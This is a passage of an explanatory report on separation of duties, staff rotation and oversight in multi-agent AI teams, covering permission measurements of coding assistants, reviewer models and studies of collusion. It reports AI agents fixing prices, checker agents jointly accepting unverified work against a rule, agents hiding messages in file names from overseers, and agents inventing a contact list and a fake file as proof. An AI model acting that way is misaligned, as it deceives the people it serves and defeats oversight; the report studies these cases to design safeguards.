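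A new conversation may not remove every bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models check answers against criteria that a program could verify, such as whether code passed a test. Some models were over 50 per cent more likely to mark a failed answer as passing if they had written it, and on one coding benchmark GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

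Other researchers doubt that models favour their own work because it is their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early studies did not separate bias from quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75 per cent of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs chose Haiku's about 64 per cent of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for documented code, and no model showed significant self-preference once the researchers removed such differences in style.

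The objection about quality does not apply to the study by Pombal and colleagues, because they counted only answers that had failed. But a model may approve its own faulty code because whatever led it to make the fault also keeps it from detecting it. For a company choosing an approver, the explanation matters less than the fact that the fault gets through. The safest approver for an invoice is probably an agent that uses a different model and starts with a fresh conversation, supported by simple checks that use no model, such as comparing the amount with the purchase order.

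### Counting the parties an action needs

Role names and permission settings do not always show how many parties an action needs. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring this, which starts with a list of outcomes, such as deleting a file or paying a client, and identifies which groups of principals could bring about each one. A principal is a person or agent to whom permissions are granted and actions are attributed.

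They look for minimal sufficient coalitions. A coalition is sufficient if its members can bring about the outcome together, and minimal if they could not do so without every member. Their example is a bank where a case handler wants to compensate a client:

- If the handler has no access to payments, no coalition can pay the client.
- If the handler can pay directly, the handler alone is a minimal sufficient coalition.
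- If the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve it, the coalition is the handler and the reviewer together.

Chen, Jing and colleagues use these coalitions to calculate three scores for a system. Let *N* be the number of outcomes on the list, *K* the number the system can bring about, and *m*(*x*) the size of the smallest coalition for outcome *x*.

System Authority = *K* / *N*

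Authority Separation = Σ *m*(*x*) / *K*, summed over the outcomes that are possible

Principal Authority of *p* = (1 / *N*) Σ 1 / *d*(*p*, *x*), summed over all outcomes

Here *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes principal *p*. A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, ½ for one that needs one partner, and 0 for one in which it has no necessary part. System Authority rises from the first bank to the second, and Authority Separation rises from the second to the third.

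The same method distinguishes the three invoice rules. In a team of five agents, the simple dynamic rule lets any one agent prepare and approve an invoice by changing role, so the smallest coalition has one member even though the payment passes through two roles. The static rule, with three preparers and two approvers, requires two agents for every payment and allows six possible pairs. The history-based rule also requires two agents but allows any of the ten possible pairs, so it divides authority as firmly as the static rule and gives the coordinator more choice.

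### What the settings change in three coding assistants

Chen, Jing and colleagues applied their method to OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode, three coding assistants that can run programs and change files on a user's computer. The researchers listed 599 outcomes, including reading private files, changing access rights and deploying software. Each outcome had a strict test of completion. Replacing a password or key, for example, counted only if the new one worked and the old one no longer did. They examined 13 combinations of settings, using the products' source code and controlled trials.

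Codex has three main settings. In Ask for approval, the user reviews certain actions, and in Approve for me, a model called Guardian reviews them. Full Access removes the review.

| Codex setting | Outcomes the assistant can bring about alone | Outcomes that also need a reviewer | Impossible outcomes | Principals per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | 318 | 279 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Approve for me | 318 | 279 | 2 | 1.467 |
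| Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The figure of 1.467 is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597. Full Access adds only two outcomes to the 597 that were already possible. Its main effect is that Codex no longer needs anyone else for 279 of those 597. If one of those actions goes wrong, an investigator will find no reviewer who could have stopped it by refusing consent.

The assistant's own score shows the same change. With review, its Principal Authority is

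(318 + 279 / 2) / 599 = 0.764

because it gets full credit for the 318 outcomes it can bring about alone and half credit for the 279 it shares. Under Full Access its score is 1.000. The user's score in Ask for approval is 0.233, all of it from the shared outcomes.

Guardian scores 0.457, almost twice the user's score, although both review the same 279 outcomes. The difference comes from 134 outcomes that Guardian can produce on its own. Most only involve reading information, but 27 change things such as the state of a terminal or a connection between programs. The title "reviewer" therefore does not fully describe Guardian's permissions.

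"Ask for approval" and "Approve for me" get the same score for separation, although a person reviews the actions in the first and a model reviews them in the second. Chen, Jing and colleagues acknowledge that they count every reviewer as a separate principal, however careful or independent it is, so their scores measure separate permissions, not independent judgement. They also cite Anthropic's observation that people accept most permission requests, so having a human reviewer does not guarantee careful judgement either.

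In OpenCode, the Build and Plan roles had the same authority. Build is for writing software, while Plan is mainly for planning and limits ordinary file editing. Each could bring about the same 537 outcomes alone, so both had a Principal Authority of 537 / 599, or 0.896. Plan restricts one way of making changes but keeps other permissions that lead to the same results. Assigning Plan to an agent to keep it from altering files would therefore change how the agent usually works without dividing or reducing its authority.

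Gemini CLI also has a Plan setting, but its version makes a large difference because it removes the agent's general tool for running commands.

| Gemini CLI setting | Possible outcomes | Principals per outcome | Principals per outcome with a reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 552 | 1.857 | 2.837 |
| Auto-edit | 552 | 1.692 | 2.672 |
| Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 1.993 |
| Plan | 76 | 1.092 | 1.947 |

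The Default setting requires the user's confirmation for 473 outcomes, while Yolo requires it for only seven. But Yolo with a reviewing model has a higher separation score than Default without one. A company that set a minimum score could therefore meet it with almost no human involvement. If it wants a person to be able to stop a risky action, it has to specify which principals must take part as well as how many.

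The scores also show only what is possible, not how likely or harmful it is, and reading a private file counts as much as deploying software. If the researchers missed a way to bring about an outcome, the system may have more authority or less separation than they reported. The researchers also tested particular versions of products that change often. The scores are still better evidence about permissions than the names of the settings, because the researchers checked what each configuration could do.

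### When more agents duplicate authority

Adding an agent to a team can divide authority or duplicate it. Chen, Jing and colleagues show the difference with a single outcome:

| Team | Who can bring about the outcome | Principal Authority | Principals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | A | A: 1 | 1 |
| A second agent with the same permission | A or B | A: 1, B: 1 | 1 |
| A reviewer whose approval is necessary | A and R together | A: ½, R: ½ | 2 |

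Adding either a reviewer or a second agent with the same authority as the first produces a team of two. Only the reviewer makes it harder for one agent to act alone, because the second agent leaves the first agent's authority unchanged.

The coding assistants often duplicate authority when they start helpers. An eligible helper in Codex has the same Principal Authority as the main assistant, 0.764 with review and 1.000 with Full Access. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for looking through code, but it scores 0.896, the same as the agent that started it. Gemini CLI's helpers vary more. Its Generalist matches the main assistant in most settings, its Investigator scores 0.115 without a reviewing model, and its help agent scores 0.

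Suppose each agent in a payment system has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly releasing money in a given month, and that agents' failures are unrelated. If ten agents can each pay alone, the chance of at least one wrong payment is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. If the company instead has one preparer and one approver, and a wrong payment requires both to fail, the chance is 0.01 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, it rises to about 0.5 per cent. Dividing the permissions still helps a great deal, but the correlation makes a wrong payment about 50 times more likely than it would be if the two agents' failures were unrelated.

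Duplicated authority also widens an investigation. If any of ten agents could have made a payment alone, their permissions do not help identify which one did, and the investigator must rely entirely on the log.

### Permissions that an agent can pass down but not give itself

An agent that starts helpers needs to give them permissions, which risks spreading permissions through the team. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that limits this risk. A harness is the program that runs an agent. In L3M, a person gives permissions to the agent at the top of a tree of agents. That agent can start child agents and grant them permissions, and the children may be able to do the same, but no agent can grant permissions to itself.

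When an agent starts a child, L3M compares the request with the agent's own permissions. In symbols,

*G*(child) ⊆ *G*(parent)

where *G* is the set of permissions an agent holds. If the request asks for more, L3M refuses it outright instead of trimming it. Parents also lend children part of their budget of model calls, so starting more agents does not create more budget.

L3M stores an agent's role separately from its identity. The role, which Eisenach and colleagues call a persona, is a set of instruction and memory files that several agents can use at once. Each agent has its own name, log and permissions, and cannot write to the record of its permissions. Giving an agent the persona of an approver would therefore change its instructions without letting it approve anything. The log stays with the agent's name when its persona changes, as a history-based rule would require.

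These rules keep permissions from growing as they pass down the tree, but they do not stop one agent from holding permissions that should be separate. A coordinator can let one child prepare payments and another approve them only if it holds both permissions itself. By the AuthorityLens measure, it could then pay an invoice alone. To avoid this, a person would have to grant the approval permission to an agent outside the coordinator's tree. The coordinator could still decide which invoices to send to that agent, so the division of work could stay fluid even with the approval permission fixed.

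L3M does include some divisions of duties that apply to every agent. For example, an agent can edit the file that controls how a program is built, but only a person can approve it. The approval applies to the exact contents the person read, and any later edit cancels it. This rule is static because no agent can ever take the person's role.

Eisenach and colleagues stress that other divisions of duties are optional in L3M. A designer can have one agent build a program and another run it, so that neither can do both. Another pattern would suit invoices, which may contain malicious instructions. An agent with no project files or network access reads the invoice and answers a fixed question, and a program reduces its reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". The agent with the power to act receives only that word. A malicious invoice could still cause a wrong answer, but it could not pass instructions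 to that agent.

Many of L3M's central rules have mathematical proofs, including the limits on a child's permissions and the ban on self-granting. The proofs cover individual software checks, not the safety of a whole session. They also do not limit what a person may grant later, so a careless manager could still give one agent the power to both prepare and approve the same payment.

By default, L3M also has a second model review any action that it can neither undo nor confine in advance. The reviewer has no tools, so unlike Guardian it cannot carry out actions itself. If the agent and the reviewer still disagree after a short exchange, a person decides. The reviewer is normally a smaller model, but if the user has not set one up, L3M uses the agent's own model. The reviewer's permissions are still separate in that case, but its judgement may be much less independent.

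Eisenach and colleagues tested review on 37 computer tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. Review increased the number of model calls by about 85 per cent and typically delayed each reviewed action by 8.6 seconds. The share of tasks solved did not change significantly. About 6 per cent of reviewed actions ended with the agent choosing a safer tool, 2 per cent with the agent withdrawing the action, and 2.4 per cent in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle. The tests did not include deliberately harmful actions, so they did not measure how many of these the reviewer would catch.

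## Staff rotation and collusion

Separation of duties works only if the agents involved act independently. If the agent that prepares invoices colludes with the agent that approves them, a false payment can go through even though the two have separate permissions. Collusion here means coordination against the interests of those the agents serve or are meant to check. The risk of collusion is the strongest accountability argument for changing roles, because collusion takes time to develop and rotation can disrupt it.

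Governments already rotate staff to limit collusion. The German federal government issued a directive on rotating staff in sensitive posts in 1998, and the anti-corruption centre U4 describes how customs administrations move officials between offices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists rotation among the human safeguards it examines for use with AI. It notes that regulators who deal with the same industry for years can come to share the industry's outlook.

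### Abbink's bribery experiment

Rotation's effect on corruption is hard to measure in a real office because nobody knows how many bribes are paid. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) therefore had volunteers at the University of Bonn, mostly students, play a bribery game for money. The journal version appeared in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

One player takes the part of a firm and the other that of a public official, though the instructions never mention bribery. Each round goes as follows:

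1. The firm may offer the official 1 to 9 talers, the game's currency. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers.
2. The official accepts or refuses. The official receives three times the amount the firm pays, but accepting carries a 0.3 per cent risk that both players lose all their earnings and leave the game.
3. The official makes an honest or a harmful decision. The honest one gives each player 36 talers. The harmful one gives the firm 56 and the official 30, and takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

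The harm to the others comes to 48 talers, which is always more than the pair gains.

In an earlier experiment with the same game, 18 pairs had played 30 rounds without changing partners. Abbink recruited 54 new people and paired them at random each round, without telling them who their partners were.

| Measure | Fixed pairs | Random partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
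| Rounds with a harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per person per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Rotation reduced bribes by 44 per cent and harmful decisions by 67 per cent. Harmful decisions fell more than bribes because rotation changed the officials' behaviour as well as the firms'. Officials refused bribes about as often as before, but they were more likely to take the money and then decide honestly.

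Later experiments broadly agree. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials paired with strangers were again less likely to reciprocate bribes, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to repaying bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered a bribe, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

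These experiments measure how often misconduct happens. They do not test whether anyone could trace it afterwards.

### When a bribe pays

Game theory explains why the prospect of meeting again matters. In a bribery game, a bribe of 6 talers leaves both players with the same amount if the official returns the favour.

| What happens | Firm earns | Official earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe, then a harmful decision | 48 | 48 |
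| Bribe, then an honest decision | 28 | 54 |
| No bribe and an honest decision | 36 | 36 |

If the official and the firm will never meet again, the official earns more by keeping the bribe and deciding honestly. A firm that expects this has no reason to offer a bribe, because it would lose 8 talers.

If they may meet again, the firm can stop bribing an official who cheats it. Let δ be the probability, after each round, that the same two players meet again. Leaving aside the small risk of disqualification, returning the favour pays for the official if

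48 / (1 − δ) ≥ 54 + 36δ / (1 − δ)

The left side is what the official can expect to earn from returning every favour. The right side is what the official can expect from cheating once, which brings 54 talers immediately and 36 in each later round. The condition holds when δ is at least 1/3. Cheating gains 6 talers now but loses 12 in each later round, so the official must expect at least half a further deal on average for returning favours to be worthwhile. Rotating staff after every case reduces δ to zero, so the condition fails.

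Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same kind of threshold for two sellers who keep their prices high:

δ ≥ (profit from undercutting − profit from colluding) / (profit from undercutting − profit from competing)

Here δ measures how much a seller values future profits. Replacing the profits with the official's earnings gives (54 − 48) / (54 − 36), which is again 1/3.

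Slow rotation may achieve little, because an official who handles twenty of a firm's cases before moving on can expect further bribes for most of that time. Abbink's fixed pairs exchanged bribes even though they knew the game would end after 30 rounds. In theory, a known final round should prevent this, since neither player has a reason to be loyal in the last round or, knowing that, in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Rotation also does not stop every corrupt deal, as officials with changing partners still made the harmful decision in one round out of seven.

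### What rotation costs

Abbink's experiment leaves out the cost of rotating officials. They have to learn a new job each time, and they need broader skills, which may mean higher pay. The rotating groups earned 2.63 talers more per person per round, so rotation would have been worthwhile only if it cost less than that.

Company auditing involves a similar trade-off. A company pays the firm that audits its accounts, sometimes the same firm for decades, so the auditor has a reason not to upset the client. American law makes the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. European Union law makes listed companies change the firm itself, normally after ten years. A new auditor has less of a relationship with the client to protect, and the old one knows that a successor will look at the same accounts. But the new auditor does not yet know where the client's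 records are weak and may miss problems its predecessor would have noticed.

AI agents also lose knowledge when they start fresh, though a replacement can read a client's files much faster than a new auditor can. Rotation can also spread a pattern across so many agents that none of them notices it. If a supplier raises its prices slightly every week and a different agent approves each invoice, no agent may see enough to object, and an investigator will find a dozen approvals that each looked reasonable. A person or program has to review the whole series of invoices to catch the increase.

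### AI agents that fix prices

Rotation can break up collusion between AI agents only if the collusion depends on a relationship. A pricing game that Anthropic described in August 2026 suggests that agents may collude without much of a relationship. Three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

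Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement. Sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if competition drove prices down to cost, and Anthropic does not report how high the prices were. It also did not replace any agents during the game.

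Keppo and colleagues provide evidence that AI sellers also set higher prices when they value future profits. Two agents instructed to value future profits settled on prices 22 per cent above the competitive level, while two instructed to consider only the current round charged the competitive price. This fits the repeated-game account, but it does not show that rotation would help. An official who moves to another office loses the future bribes, whereas an agent's concern for future profits comes from its prompt. If the company replaces the agent, the new one will probably get the same prompt, so the seller will still have the same reason to keep prices high.

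*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports a small experiment comparing fixed and changing partners. In the game, each player earns more by betraying the other, though both do better if they cooperate. In earlier research, people had cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing ones. None of the five small open models tested showed a drop close to that. Qwen always cooperated in both versions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed. The comparison is rough because the models are weak by current standards, and the changing partners had no memory while the fixed ones did.

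### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents may also collude without any relationship because they run on the same model and respond to a situation in the same way. In one of Anthropic's software tests, 30 agents started at the same time and 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". From that group alone, the probability that two randomly chosen agents picked the same name is

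(18 × 17) / (30 × 29) = 35 per cent

In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to pick one option from a short list, with no instruction to match anyone. In one set of questions, people matched one another 1.12 times as often as they would by chance, compared with 2.02 times for Llama models and 1.77 times for Qwen models. Models also coordinated better within a family than across families.

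The same thing happens with prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies. All 220 Gemini agents opened at a price of 3.00 and all 220 Claude agents at 2.50, before any had seen a rival's price. The competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00 throughout, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement. Replacing one of these agents with another copy before the market opened would have changed nothing.

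Approvals could fail in the same way. If ten copies of a model all tend to approve a certain kind of invoice without proper checks, rotating the job among them puts more names in the log but adds no protection. But a shared disposition does not always favour collusion. In another of Anthropic's games, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered their scores. Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

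### Replacing one of two colluding agents

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, came closest to testing staff rotation on AI agents. Two agents each inspected a piece of code for bugs, then accepted or rejected the other's result. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had received the other's complete log. The logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and the channel between the agents held 200, so an agent could comply only by rejecting. But agents earned points when their verdict matched whether the work was correct, which usually favoured accepting. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted anyway.

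After a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point under different conditions, using 15 pairs for each of three models. Cahyono replaced an agent with a newcomer by wiping the agent's memory. The table gives the share of the next five rounds in which both agents broke the rule while the reward continued.

| Who was replaced | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
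|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| One agent | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents | 12% | 79% | 16% |

With GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, replacing one agent helped and replacing both helped more, which means that much of the collusion depended on what the agents remembered. With DeepSeek, replacing both was no better than replacing one, because new agents soon began accepting unverified work on their own. Their collusion came mainly from how the model responded to the reward. Rotation therefore did much less for DeepSeek than for the other two models, and a company could not know how well it would work for its own agents without testing.

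When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent, the newcomers never accepted unverified work, so no round counted as collusive. But the agents that remained still accepted it in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of their verdicts across the three models. A company that looked only for joint violations would conclude that it had solved the problem, even though half of its checkers were still breaking the rule.

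Wiping both memories after the reward stopped ended the collusion completely. When only the past messages, the private notes or the reasons for earlier verdicts were deleted, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted material. An agent that moves to a new role with its conversation intact is therefore likely to keep colluding. This makes the auditors' dilemma worse, because the memory that preserves knowledge of a client may also preserve a bad practice. A company could try handing over facts about the client but no record of past approvals, though the experiment did not test this.

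Memory can also survive outside the agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an attack in which OpenAI's agents used file names in a compromised system as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. New agents with blank memories could learn an old arrangement from such shared files, so rotation has to include checking what earlier agents left behind.

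The most effective change in Cahyono's experiment was to make the rule possible to follow. Once the channel could carry complete logs, agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Cahyono regards the original rule-breaking as a reasonable response to a rule nobody could follow, which makes it milder than bribery. The experiment measures accountability more directly than most because it tests whether a check still works after a change of staff.

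### Changing the model as well as the agent

Because copies of one model may share a disposition, Cahyono also tried replacing one agent with a newcomer that ran on a different model from the agent that stayed. This did not prevent collusion. With the reward still in place, it formed again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. When both agents were new and ran on the same pair of models, collusion formed in only 38 of 90 runs, so having one experienced colluder made it much more likely.

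Lee's markets show that the choice of model affects collusion more than the variety of models does. The table's collusion index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit.

| Four sellers | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 |
| All GPT | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini and two DeepSeek | 0.73 |
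| One of each | 0.02 |

Replacing two of four DeepSeek agents with Gemini agents to break up a cartel would probably strengthen it. GPT's prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, so its negative score does not indicate healthy competition. Only the market with one agent from each company was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. Across all the mixed markets, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

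*Institutional AI* (2026) reports similar results for pairs of firms that choose how much to produce. On a scale from 0 to 4, collusion averaged 2.98 when both firms used the same model and 3.22 when they used different ones. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a large model with a smaller one left prices 21 per cent above the competitive level, almost the same as for two large ones. Prices fell much further when the agents differed in their goals or in what they could see. They were 10 per cent above the competitive level when only one agent valued the future, and 7 per cent above it when only one could see its rival's past prices.

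Anderson still recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch, because copies of one model may start misbehaving together. The pricing results do not contradict this, because every seller in those markets profited from high prices, whereas a monitor need not gain anything from the conduct it checks. A company that uses a different model as a monitor should also make sure the monitor does not earn a better score by approving more work.

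Penalties may reduce collusion more than either rotation or variety. In *Institutional AI*, half of the ungoverned runs ended in severe collusion. A ban in the prompt reduced the share only to 44 per cent, while a program that detected suspicious patterns and imposed fines and suspensions reduced it to 6 per cent. The program also recorded each case and penalty in a log that nobody could edit, so an investigator could see what the firm had done and which rule applied.

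### Who decides the rotation

In Abbink's experiment, a computer drew the partners. Agents that choose their own roles, as in Dochkina's experiment, could use that freedom to keep working with the same partners. Suppose ten agents can all prepare and approve invoices, and agents 1 and 2 have agreed to collude. A rule against approving one's own work does not stop them, because they can switch roles to approve each other's invoices.

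If a program outside the team draws the approver at random, agent 1's invoice reaches a colluding approver with probability

(*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of agents and *k* is the number that collude. With two colluders among ten, this is one invoice in nine. If the agents pick approvals from a shared list, agent 2 can try to claim every invoice that agent 1 prepares. Random draws lose their value as *k* grows, and if all ten agents share the same disposition, the probability is 1 however the program draws them.

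Imposed rotation also gives an investigator a baseline. A random draw should send about 10 of agent 1's 90 invoices to agent 2. If agent 2 approved 60, somebody has interfered with the draw. When agents choose for themselves, the same 60 approvals might mean only that agent 2 knows the supplier well.

A coordinating agent is a poor choice for drawing the approvers, because it could be colluding with the agents they check. *Colosseum* (2026), a set of tests for collusion in cooperative teams, found that the success of collusion depends partly on whether the colluders hold influential roles. Few roles have more influence than deciding who checks whom. An ordinary program can make the draw while the coordinator assigns the rest of the work.

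Even an honest draw depends on knowing which agents are really different. Idowu and colleagues note that anyone can copy an agent, alter it slightly and redeploy it under another name at almost no cost. If a rotation record shows "agent 2" leaving and "agent 11" arriving, both names could refer to the same model with the same memory. As in the contract example, the record should note when two agents run on the same model and, after a rotation, what the new agent was allowed to remember.

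## Human oversight and legal responsibility when roles change

Rotation records and random draws work best when one organisation runs the whole team. When agents from several companies share a task, no company can read all the logs or stop all the agents, and a person harmed by a mistake may not know which companies took part. Guidance on this problem comes from a framework for the Australian government, legal texts and practitioners' advice. It concerns accountability more than the quality of the agents' work, and none of it measures how well the proposed safeguards work.

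### Agents that cross company boundaries

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute published the Australian framework in August 2026. They sort multi-agent systems into three tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trusting another agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | The same organisation runs it | A company's internal help desk |
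| Federated governance | Several organisations, or a mediator such as a marketplace | A shared agreement binds its owner | Sellers' agents in an online marketplace |
| Open environments | No central authority | Verification, if it is possible at all | An agent dealing with a stranger's agent on the web |

A company can move to another tier without noticing. For example, if a customer sends an agent to a help desk designed for people, the company's agents are now dealing with an agent that the company doesn't govern.

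Work that crosses company boundaries can fail in new ways. Each company's logs cover only its own side, and a company can't undo a commitment alone once another has acted on it. Agents may also interpret the same data differently. In one of the framework's examples, a buyer's agent orders coffee with the quantity "18" and the delivery date "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent understands 18 crates on 3 July.

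Most of this prepares for systems that are still uncommon. The organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, even within their own business. The framework's controls come from existing research and practice, and each organisation decides which are worth the cost.

### One vacancy and three companies

Suppose a hotel chain receives 600 applications for a night manager job. Its AI agent sends them to a recruitment agency, whose agent screens them. A third company's agent checks the certificates of the applicants who pass. All three companies have accepted the terms of the same hiring platform, so this is federated governance.

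On Monday, the chain's criteria exclude anyone with an employment gap of more than a year. That evening, the agency's agent runs short of capacity and passes the last 200 applications to the certificate checker, which becomes a screener. On Tuesday, the chain deletes the gap rule because a lawyer warns that it disadvantages people returning from parental leave. On Wednesday, the new screener rejects a woman who had spent 14 months at home with a baby.

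The chain may have told only the agency about the change. The agency may have received the new criteria and failed to forward them, or the checking company's agent may have received them and kept using the old ones. Each explanation puts a different company at fault, and no company can determine which is correct from its own log alone.

Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. To repair it, they propose a shared identity system that links each agent to a responsible person or organisation, a shared log that reveals any tampering, and a signature from each company on the records of its own agents. The signature commits the company to its account, so the agency could not later produce a different version of what it forwarded on Tuesday, but it does not prove that an action took place.

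Other controls could have prevented the rejection. The framework recommends that an agent delegating work give the recipient narrower permissions than its own. The certificate checker might have been allowed to recommend decisions on those 200 applications until Friday, but not to send rejections.

The framework also recommends checking an agent's authority before every important action instead of once at the start. In one example, a procurement agent has permission to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its owner notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked the limit only on the first day, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The screener made the same kind of mistake with the hiring criteria, and a check before each rejection would have caught it. A delay before sending rejections would also have left time to withdraw this one.

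### Overseeing a role or an action

A human overseer knows what to expect from an agent with a fixed role. If the third company's agent only checks certificates, a rejection from it is a warning sign that someone can notice without reading the application. A fixed sequence also gives the overseer a natural point for approval, such as when the screener hands over its shortlist.

Some evidence supports putting an approval point early. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure. Later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. For the vacancy, this suggests that a person should approve both the criteria before screening begins and the shortlist at the end.

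When roles change, the overseer needs substitutes for these advantages.

| What the overseer needs | With fixed roles | With fluid roles |
|---|---|---|
| A way to recognise unusual behaviour | The agent's usual job | Limits on each kind of action, whichever agent takes it |
| A chance to step in | The handoff between two known roles | Approval of serious actions and notice of every handover |
| Someone to ask | The person in charge of that role | A named owner of the whole task |

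Limits on actions have an advantage even in teams with fixed roles, because an agent's title can fail to match its permissions, as it did with OpenCode's Plan role. The hotel chain could require a person's approval for every rejection, whichever agent proposed it. But if the chain shortlists 30 people, a person has to review 570 rejections. At three minutes each, that takes 28.5 hours, and a tired reviewer may start approving them without thinking.

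Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when the workload exceeds that limit. They also suggest planting known errors among the decisions. If the chain adds 20 wrong rejections to the queue and the reviewer catches 13, about a third of such errors are getting through.

They also suggest letting software handle low-risk decisions so that people have time for serious ones. This requires care, because the difficulty of a decision is a poor guide to whether it could harm somebody. A rule about employment gaps looks like a simple check of dates, so the chain might well have left it to the software, and no person would have seen the rejection that mattered.

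Limits on what an agent can do can also fail when agents ask one another for help. If the certificate checker can't send rejections, it might ask the chain's email agent to send one, and the email agent might assume the request is legitimate. Security engineers call an agent misled in this way a confused deputy. The email agent should check whether the chain has authorised the rejection, however official the request looks.

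The framework proposes a short, human-readable record for handovers, covering the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the task and the relevant context. When a handover changes a role, the record should also include the new permissions and the version of the criteria in use.

Such records help only if they are accurate. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Claude created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A handover note with the line "the client has confirmed the criteria" could mislead agents in the same way unless it links to the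 confirmation.

People had to intervene to end that search, so an overseer needs the power to stop the work as well as comment on it. The owner of the vacancy might be the chain's head of recruitment, who has no automatic authority over the other companies' agents. The contracts would have to give the owner the right to pause those agents.

Fixed roles would not make all of this unnecessary, because the agency's original screener could also have used an outdated rule. But with fixed roles, it would have been clear which agent to update on Tuesday. After the handover, identifying that agent required an accurate record.

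### A practitioner's case for clear roles

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (June 2026) recommends that every person and agent have a defined role and the tools to match. One of the company's engineering teams began keeping a roster of its people and agents, and found that specific roles made it easier to track who was responsible for a task. Anthropic suggests that other teams test whether they can write down their roster and say what each member owns.

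Some of the advice is more flexible. Agents may start other agents to handle particular jobs. People and agents work in shared message threads, so any of them can pick up where another left off. People set the goals and make the most important decisions. The roster helps people keep track of the team without fixing every task in advance.

Anthropic also advises giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable, and tracking reliability separately for each type of task. In one group, people began by reviewing the agents' work and eventually let them handle 500 bug fixes independently. Separate tracking is useful when roles are fluid because an agent trusted in one role is not automatically trusted in the next. For example, the certificate checker might have had a perfect record with certificates, but that did not earn it the freedom to reject applicants.

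The article is a product blog post promoting Claude Tag, Anthropic's tool for using Claude in team conversations. It contains no measurements of accountability, and its examples come from inside one company. Anthropic recommends sharing information freely with everyone within a security boundary, but a hotel chain could not do this with applicants' personal data when two outside companies are involved. Companies that can't share everything have to rely more on handover records.

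### Duties under the EU AI Act

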